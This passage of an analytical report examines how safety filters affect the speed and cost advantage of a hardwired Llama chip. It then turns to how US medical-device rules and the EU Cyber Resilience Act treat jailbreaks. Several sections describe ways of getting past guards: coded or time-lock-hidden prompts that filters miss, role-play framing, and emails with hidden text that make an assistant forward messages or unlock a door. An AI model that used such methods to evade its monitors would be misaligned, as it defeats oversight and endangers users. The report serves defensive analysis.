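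Filtering would remove most of the HC1's speed advantage over a faster rival. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* quotes Taalas's figure of 1,981 tokens per second for the same Llama model on hardware from Cerebras, another maker of AI chips. The HC1 would be 8.6 times as fast as that without a filter, but only about twice as fast with 100 milliseconds of filtering on both.

The HC1's exact speed matters much less than the filter's. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions in the public demo. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes only about two milliseconds longer than it would at 17,000.

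An operator could run the filter on the question while the model is writing. On the H200 this would add no delay, because the filter would finish long before the answer. On the HC1 the answer would be ready after 18 milliseconds, but the filter would need another 82.

Someone chatting with the model would probably not notice a 118-millisecond wait, but the delay adds up when a program uses the model many times in a row. An agent that needs 100 answers, each depending on the last, would take 1.8 seconds on the HC1 without a filter and 11.8 seconds with one on every step. Bajic says automated agents need responses within milliseconds, and gives this as a reason for building such a chip.

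### How long current guards take

In practice, a filter can add a delay of anywhere from under ten milliseconds to more than ten seconds. Meta's Llama Guard models read a question or an answer and write a short verdict. Its Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a much smaller classifier that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. It can also label a text "controversial", which a strict operator can treat as unsafe and a lenient one as safe (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

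OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about whether a text breaks a written policy supplied by the operator, which takes time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers can change the policy without training a new classifier, which would suit the owner of a frozen model.

The next table applies measured delays to the speed example. The delays come from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), *BabelSafe* (2026) and *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026). *GLiGuard* introduces a guard of the same name with only 0.3 billion weights.

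| Guard | Delay per check | HC1's advantage over the H200 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74-fold | |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 9 ms | 49-fold | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion weights) | 26 ms | 30-fold | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | about 53 ms | 19-fold | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | about 110 ms | 11-fold | *BabelSafe* |
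| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 426 ms | 3.9-fold | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | about 13 s | 1.1-fold | *BabelSafe* |

The three sources used different texts and sometimes different processors, so small differences between their figures mean little. The two delays from Zaratiana and colleagues are for short texts of 64 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GLiGuard took 73 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 486. The assumed 100 milliseconds is still a fair estimate for a Llama Guard model with eight billion weights.

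A guard's delay depends on how much it writes as well as its size. In the tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, the four-billion-weight Qwen3Guard was no faster than the eight-billion one on short texts. Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion weights, took only 85 milliseconds because it answers with a single "yes" or "no". GLiGuard writes nothing and instead reads the text once, together with the list of possible labels, and scores each label.

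Guards that write out their reasoning are the slowest, but they may not need to write it. One such guard, GuardReasoner, writes about 285 tokens per check. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it to replace that text with a few internal steps. For the version with eight billion weights, the time per check fell from 792 to 57 milliseconds, and accuracy rose slightly.

Published delays can be misleading if the researchers processed several texts together. Liu and colleagues give 64 milliseconds for the same Qwen3Guard that took 426 milliseconds in the table, but they used batches of eight and report the time per text. Zaratiana and colleagues also used batches of eight and got 14 texts a second, or about 71 milliseconds each, so the two studies agree. A user whose question is in such a batch waits for the whole batch, which takes more than half a second.

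Some checks also take much longer than the average. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that turns a question into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier then assesses. On an old Nvidia T4 processor, one version finished half its checks within 41 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 325. Delays that long would make the filter unusable for a robot that needs an instruction every few milliseconds, even if the average were much lower.

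### How much accuracy a small guard gives up

On standard tests, a small guard can be nearly as accurate as a large one. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100. These are average scores from Zaratiana and colleagues:

| Guard | Weights | Harmful questions | Harmful answers |
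|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

The Qwen team found a similarly small gap within its own model family. On English questions, the 0.6-billion-weight version averaged 88.1 and the eight-billion one 90.0, although the team used whichever of the strict and lenient settings scored better on each test. More computing doesn't guarantee more accurate classification. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the smaller model matches the larger one on one public test and slightly beats it on another. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than either.

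Average scores obscure some of what a small guard gets wrong. GLiGuard scored only 74.3 on XSTest, which includes harmless material resembling harmful material, while Qwen3Guard scored 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still want to fix two faults. GLiGuard reacts to alarming words in harmless texts, which annoys ordinary users, and it can miss harmful requests framed as role-play, which gives attackers an obvious method to try.

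A larger guard model doesn't necessarily detect more attacks. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), the one-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 detected 76% of about 100 attack prompts. The eight-billion version detected 33%, and a compressed copy of it detected 28% and took more than twice as long. The smaller model may not be better, because a guard that flags nearly everything would also have a high detection rate. An operator therefore can't choose a guard by size and should test candidates on the attacks and ordinary requests the product is likely to receive.

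### What happens to the price advantage

*Taalas HC1* puts the chip's cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, which is about 13 times cheaper than the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same Llama on 20 February 2026. If each service also pays $0.10 per million tokens for a guard, the totals are $0.1075 and $0.20, and the HC1 service is only 1.9 times cheaper. The guard accounts for 93% of that service's cost. Even if the chip cost nothing to run, the service would still cost half as much as its rival.

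The $0.0075 figure calls for some caution because the article's author had worked for Taalas as a contractor, and it may be an estimate of what the chip costs to run rather than a price anyone can pay. It is at least well above the cost of electricity. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip takes about a minute to produce a million tokens, which would use about $0.0003 of electricity at 200 watts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

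The $0.10 for the guard is an assumption based on the cost of renting an eight-billion-weight model. It is probably too high for a busy service, because a guard mostly reads, and an ordinary processor can read many texts at once. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that one Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro, working through a large set of questions, averaged 7.4 milliseconds per question with Llama Guard 4 and 24.7 with the 120-billion-weight gpt-oss-safeguard.

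If renting that processor costs a dollar an hour, which is another assumption, checking a million questions with Llama Guard 4 costs about $2. A million 300-token answers would cost $2.25 on the HC1 and $30 at the rival's price. Including the filter, the HC1 is about seven times cheaper if both use Llama Guard 4 and about four times cheaper if both use gpt-oss-safeguard.

So the filter may cost much less than the first calculation suggests, though it still removes nearly half of the price advantage. The estimate covers only checking the question, and assumes that the processor always has many questions waiting. Grouping questions makes each check cheaper but makes users wait longer. Zaratiana and colleagues got 2.5 checks a second from Qwen3Guard one at a time and 19 a second in batches of 16. An operator who wants to keep the HC1's speed has to pay closer to the one-at-a-time cost for each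 check.

### Checking an answer while it appears

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as they write it. Kavumba and colleagues point out that if a guard needs the whole answer, the operator must either hold back the text until the check is finished or show it unchecked and risk having to remove it.

Some newer guards check the text as the model writes it. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks every token, while *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence or part of a sentence. SentGuard holds each piece of about ten tokens until the guard approves it, and the main model writes the next piece in the meantime. One check takes 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next piece, so users don't notice most of the checks, and the whole answer arrives only 36 milliseconds late.

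This works as long as the guard checks text faster than the model writes it. When the model writes 320 tokens per second, the guard begins to fall behind and adds 102.5 milliseconds to an average answer of 160 tokens. The HC1 would write each piece in 0.6 milliseconds, so the pieces would queue up for checking. By the same reasoning, the 16 checks would add more than half a second to an answer that took nine milliseconds to write.

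Checking every token would be worse. Kavumba and colleagues note that if the system releases only checked text, the text appears at about the guard's speed. Their eight-billion-weight guard makes 105 decisions per second, so users of the HC1, which generates 17,000 tokens per second, would see only 105, less than half the speed of the unfiltered H200. If the system released text without waiting for the guard, the HC1 would write about 160 tokens during one decision, more than half of a 300-token answer. These timings come from ordinary research software, and Kavumba and colleagues expect commercial systems to be faster.

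For a chip this fast, the simplest solution is not to stream. The HC1 can finish a 160-token answer in nine milliseconds and hold it for one 36-millisecond check, so the user sees the complete text after 45 milliseconds. Stopping a harmful answer early also saves very little time. In tests by Yu and colleagues, early stopping avoided an average of up to 451 tokens per harmful answer, which the HC1 could write in 27 milliseconds.

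Waiting for the full text should also reduce false alarms. A guard that checks an answer 16 times has 16 chances to flag it wrongly, and the start of a harmless answer can look suspicious. On Yu and colleagues' test set, the standard eight-billion-weight Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe answers at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 13%.

### Ways to reduce the cost

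A small first check can send only doubtful cases to a slower guard, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Suppose Llama Prompt Guard 2 screens every question in 9 milliseconds and sends 5.5% of them, the share in Anthropic's test, to Qwen3Guard. The average delay would be 9 + 0.055 × 426, or about 32 milliseconds, and the HC1 would keep a 27-fold speed advantage. But the questions sent to Qwen3Guard would be delayed by nearly half a second.

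OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm, with small classifiers choosing what its internal reasoning guard should review. It sometimes lets the user see an answer while the review is still running. Even so, in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing. A filter on a large model can therefore take more computing than Anthropic's 1%, since a company can choose to do more checking.

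A guard can also give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. *Protect* (2025) describes a system that reaches a verdict on text in a median of 65 milliseconds, then writes its explanation for the records. The service doesn't wait for the explanation, but producing it still takes the same amount of computing.

Probes largely avoid both problems because they reuse the main model's activations. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a probe that shared the main model's calculation added about 4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while separate guards with seven to nine billion weights took 50 to 90. With a 4-millisecond delay, the HC1 would keep a 60-fold speed advantage. It is unclear whether the HC1 can run a probe, because Bajic mentions adjustable context length and adapters but not access to activations. A manufacturer could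 add a small circuit to run one, with the probe's weights in rewritable memory, but would have to plan it before making the chip.

The HC1's own Llama might also serve as the guard. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of the same eight-billion-weight Llama, and Yu and colleagues trained their guard as a rank-16 adapter on a model half that size. An operator could try loading a guard adapter onto the chip and having it check its own answers, at the chip's low price. If the chip reads at least as fast as it writes, a 500-token check would take about 30 milliseconds. The operator could retrain the adapter when a new jailbreak appeared.

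The adapter would need testing on the chip's compressed weights and would leave less memory for conversations. The guard would also share nearly all its weights with the model it checked, so a jailbreak that worked on one might well work on the other.

A manufacturer could instead build a separate guard into a second chip. That would make the guard fast and cheap but also freeze the part of the system that needs to keep up with new jailbreaks. Leaving room for an adapter on the guard chip would help, but only with problems an adapter can fix. A hardwired guard would be safest as a first check for obvious cases, followed by a replaceable one.

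Some uses need little or no filtering. A program that sorts emails into five folders can reject any output that isn't a folder name, and that check takes almost no time. An agent that takes 100 steps to write a report may need checks only on the final report and on risky steps, such as sending a message. The operator of a public chatbot has less freedom to skip checks, since any user can type anything.

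The filter also reduces the HC1's speed advantage less when a model writes a lot of private reasoning. Taalas planned a reasoning model as its second product on the HC1 platform. Suppose such a model runs at the same speed and writes 10,000 tokens of private reasoning before showing a 300-token answer. A guard that reads only the question and answer takes as long as before, but the HC1 needs 0.6 seconds to generate the text and the H200 about 45. With 100 milliseconds of filtering on both, the HC1 is still 64 times faster. The 12-fold figure applies to short answers, which today's hardwired Llama mostly produces.

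### A theorem about weak filters

Making a filter much smaller than the model also has a theoretical drawback. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to hide a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computing. Roughly, an attacker hides a harmful request this way in a prompt. The model has enough computing power to recover the request and follow it. The filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one and could block the attack only by also blocking harmless users.

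The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the filter works from outside, without access to the model's weights or activations, and lets ordinary prompts through, and that those prompts are varied enough to hide something in. Most importantly, the theorem establishes only that a vulnerable model exists. The proof constructs a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them, but it does not show that Llama 3.1 8B or any other model on the market would do so.

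A second theorem covers filters on answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, which fits a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers better than it fits instructions for making a weapon.

Ball and colleagues also tested two existing guards on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, which has eight billion weights, let 34% through, and ShieldGemma, which has two billion, let 79% through. When they disguised the prompts with simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the code. A model that can decode a disguised prompt can still act on it, and in two examples a coded prompt worked better than the plain one against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

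The theorem explains only part of these failures, because a filter with plenty of computing power can still make ordinary mistakes. One of the models the filters protected had only three billion weights, fewer than Llama Guard 2, yet about a fifth of the jailbreaks passed both the check on the question and the check on the answer.

The theorem applies only to filters with much less computing power than the model they guard, so it is a minor concern for the hardwired Llama if the guard is as large as the model. It becomes more relevant if the operator saves money with a guard like GLiGuard, which has 27 times fewer weights, though a small model is still less likely than a large one to decode a complicated hidden request correctly. A small model that reasons at length would be more worrying. If it wrote 10,000 tokens before answering, it would do about 20 times as much computing as an equally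 large guard that read only the question and answer, and might use some of that computing to decode a request the guard had missed.

The theorem does not cover probes, because they read the model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs access to a model's internals, which the buyer of a sealed chip may not have.

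## Laws that favour a locked model and laws that require updates

US medical device rules and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act treat changes to a product after sale in nearly opposite ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a particular version of a device, so a maker that changes it significantly may need a new review. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to keep dealing with security flaws for years after the sale. A hardwired model fits the FDA's approach well, but it fits the Act badly because its flaws cannot be patched in place.

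### Why makers of medical devices leave software alone

The evidence a device maker gives the FDA describes the version it tested, just as a safety test of a language model describes one set of weights. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker generally needs a new marketing submission for each significant modification to a device the FDA has cleared or approved. The law allows changes, but a maker that retrained its model every month could have to file a new submission each time, and locking the model avoids this.

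With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that this is especially useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA issued the first final version of its guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

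Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan. The table applies them to a hypothetical home blood pressure monitor. The monitor has a hardwired language model that explains the readings and a filter in rewritable memory that checks the patient's questions.

| Part | What the maker sets out | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes it plans to make | Retrain the filter on newly reported jailbreaks, at most once a month |
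| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release them | Release a new filter only if it blocks at least 95% of the reported attacks and at most 1% of 5,000 ordinary health questions |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | A stricter filter might block a question about chest pain, so the test includes questions about symptoms |

If a retrained filter blocks 97% of the attacks and 0.6% of the ordinary questions, the maker can install it on every monitor without a new application. The plan would not cover the release of a filter that blocked 2% of the ordinary questions, even if it stopped every attack.

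Now suppose the maker edits the system prompt so that the monitor also advises patients to change the dose of their medicine. The edit takes one line of text and leaves the weights unchanged, but the maker would need a new submission because the device gains a medical function that the plan doesn't cover. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still requires a new submission.

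The FDA might want stricter tests than these, and it might not need to review a small security fix at all. But the example shows why the maker of a hardwired device should plan its repairs before the first sale. If the plan covers only the filter and a later flaw needs an adapter, the maker may have to leave the flaw unfixed while it waits for FDA review.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

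The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. It excludes medical devices, which have their own EU law, so it probably wouldn't cover the blood pressure monitor. The rest of this section therefore uses another invented product, a smart-home assistant with a hardwired Llama model that answers questions, reads emails aloud and can unlock the front door.

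The main duties on its maker are in Article 13 and Annex I:

- It must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- It must make sure that security updates can deal with vulnerabilities found later, where this requirement applies to the product.
- During the support period, it must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay" in relation to the risks they pose, and normally supply security updates free of charge.
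- The support period must reflect how long people will use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.
- If the product doesn't meet the requirements, the maker must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the home among its "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale.

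Many hosted models fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that a stand-alone cloud service is not itself a product under the Act, and a chatbot on a provider's website would usually count as such a service. A cloud service is covered as part of a device, however, if the device's maker built it for that device and the device needs it to work.

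### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties are not yet in force.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties to follow |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Article 14) |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including updates and support periods |

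The EU's 2026 changes to its digital laws did not alter these dates. When the Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July, it repeated the September 2026 and December 2027 dates in its announcement. A regulation that took effect the same day postponed some duties under a different law, the AI Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation also added a provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, and that provision has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

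The technical standards explaining how makers can comply in practice with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) are running late. In July the European Commission proposed moving their 2026 deadlines back by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

An assistant placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 is exempt from the duty to provide updates unless its maker substantially modifies it after that date. The exemption covers individual units rather than the design, so a maker still producing the same assistant in 2028 has to support the new units. Under the five-year minimum, a unit placed on the market in January 2028 would need support until January 2033, when Llama 3.1 8B will be eight and a half years old.

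The reporting duty already applies to both old and new products. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available, so if no such measure ever becomes available for a flaw in a hardwired model, the final report never falls due.

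### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". The Act takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier EU regulation, where the term covers potential events and actions that could harm information systems, their users and other people. Neither definition mentions jailbreaks or requires a flaw to be in a program's code.

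The wording is broad enough to include at least some jailbreaks, and Recital 51 of the Act supports this reading. It says that makers of high-risk AI products should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a product's "use, behaviour or performance", and it gives adversarial attacks as an example of an AI-specific vulnerability. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard for high-risk AI, also covers inputs designed to make a model err. But recitals help to interpret a law and create no duties of their own, and a home assistant may not be a high-risk system under the AI Act.

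There is also a reasonable argument for leaving some jailbreaks out, because the Act deals with cybersecurity and Recital 50 leaves other safety risks to other laws. If an owner gets their own assistant to write something offensive, the output violates the maker's rules, but nobody has gained unauthorised access to a system.

It therefore matters who the attacker is and what the attack achieves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which a model treats text controlled by an attacker as instructions. The attacker may hide this text in an email or a web page, so the victim can be the person using the device. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), a legal paper that cites the Act, counts it as a security weakness that a model can easily be tricked into revealing trade secrets.

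Applied to the home assistant, the definition gives different answers in different cases:

| What happens | Is the flaw a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward the owner's messages to a stranger | Almost certainly |
| A visitor talks the assistant into unlocking the front door | Very probably |
| The owner jailbreaks it to write convincing scam emails | Unsettled, because the harm falls on other people |
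| The owner jailbreaks it to write something rude | Doubtful |
| The assistant keeps mentioning goblins | No, because there is no threat to exploit the habit |

The reporting duty is narrower because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw "without permission of the system owner". Owners who jailbreak their own assistants would therefore not normally trigger it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak through good-faith testing would not normally trigger it either, since Recital 68 excludes such discoveries from compulsory reporting.

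No official answer covers all these cases. The Commission's July guidance runs to more than 80 pages. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Commission's announcement lists scope, substantial modifications, support periods, reporting and risk assessment among the subjects the guidance covers, but does not mention jailbreaks. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the rules authoritatively.

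### Would a new filter or prompt be enough?

If a jailbreak is a vulnerability, the maker of the assistant has to deal with it, but the Act does not require the maker to repair the faulty component itself. The duty to remediate vulnerabilities "including by providing security updates" leaves room for other remedies. According to non-binding FAQs written by European Commission staff, makers need not patch every vulnerability. Depending on the risk, makers can publish a workaround, update the manual or tell users how to switch off the affected feature.

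A filter update therefore seems an acceptable remedy in principle, and it would be legally simpler than a significant change to an American medical device. Under Recital 39, a security update that reduces risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification, so it would not normally require a new assessment. The EU maker also doesn't need a plan approved in advance.

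A filter must also be good enough, because Article 13 requires makers to handle vulnerabilities "effectively". A line in the system prompt might be enough to stop the assistant from revealing harmless information, but it would be a poor defence against the visitor at the front door, who can keep rewording the request. The maker could instead update the ordinary software around the model so that the door opens only after someone enters a code. The visitor could still jailbreak the model, but could not open the door without the code.

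Protection outside the model also matters on the day of sale. By 2028, attackers will have had more than three years to publish jailbreaks for Llama 3.1 8B, so a maker could hardly claim to know of none. But the Act forbids only known *exploitable* vulnerabilities, meaning those an adversary could use effectively in practice. According to the FAQs, this depends partly on whether other controls already prevent exploitation. A maker might therefore be able to sell a product whose model has dozens of known jailbreaks, if the product's filter or door code made them useless.

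The maker can't pass the problem to Meta or the chip manufacturer, because its duties cover the whole product, including components made by others. If a component's developer doesn't help, the FAQs suggest disabling the compromised function, replacing the component or writing a patch. With a hardwired model, the maker can only replace the chip, disable functions or add protection around the model.

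### A device that cannot take updates

A maker could build the assistant with no rewritable memory for a filter, prompt or adapter, and then argue that the requirement to allow security updates does not apply. The Act lets makers leave out a requirement that is incompatible with the nature of a product, if they justify this in the technical documentation. They must still address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users.

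It is unclear whether authorities would accept this argument from a company that chose an unchangeable design when it could have included some writable memory. The exemption for incompatible requirements would have little meaning if every maker could qualify by leaving out the means of repair. Even if authorities accepted the argument, the company would still have a separate duty to remediate vulnerabilities during the support period.

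If no remedy is adequate, the last resort is to withdraw or recall the product. The FAQs present this as exceptional, but their example is close to the case of a hardwired model: a vulnerability with a very significant risk, "particularly in a hardware product", that the maker cannot adequately fix. A jailbreak that opened front doors might meet that standard if the maker had no way to disconnect the lock, but one that only produced rude answers would be unlikely to.

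The Act's update duties do not cover the devices that are hardest to update. A toy or translator with no data connection would fall outside the Act, although general product safety law could still apply. Adding a USB port for data would bring the device within the Act's scope and also give the maker a way to repair it.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes in its account of the July guidance that makers of products covered by the Act must keep reporting exploited vulnerabilities after the support period ends, even though they no longer have to fix them. If a maker discovered in 2035 that burglars were using a jailbreak on assistants it had sold in 2028 with five years of support, it would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours and tell the affected owners. Its duty under the Act to repair the assistants would have expired two years earlier.
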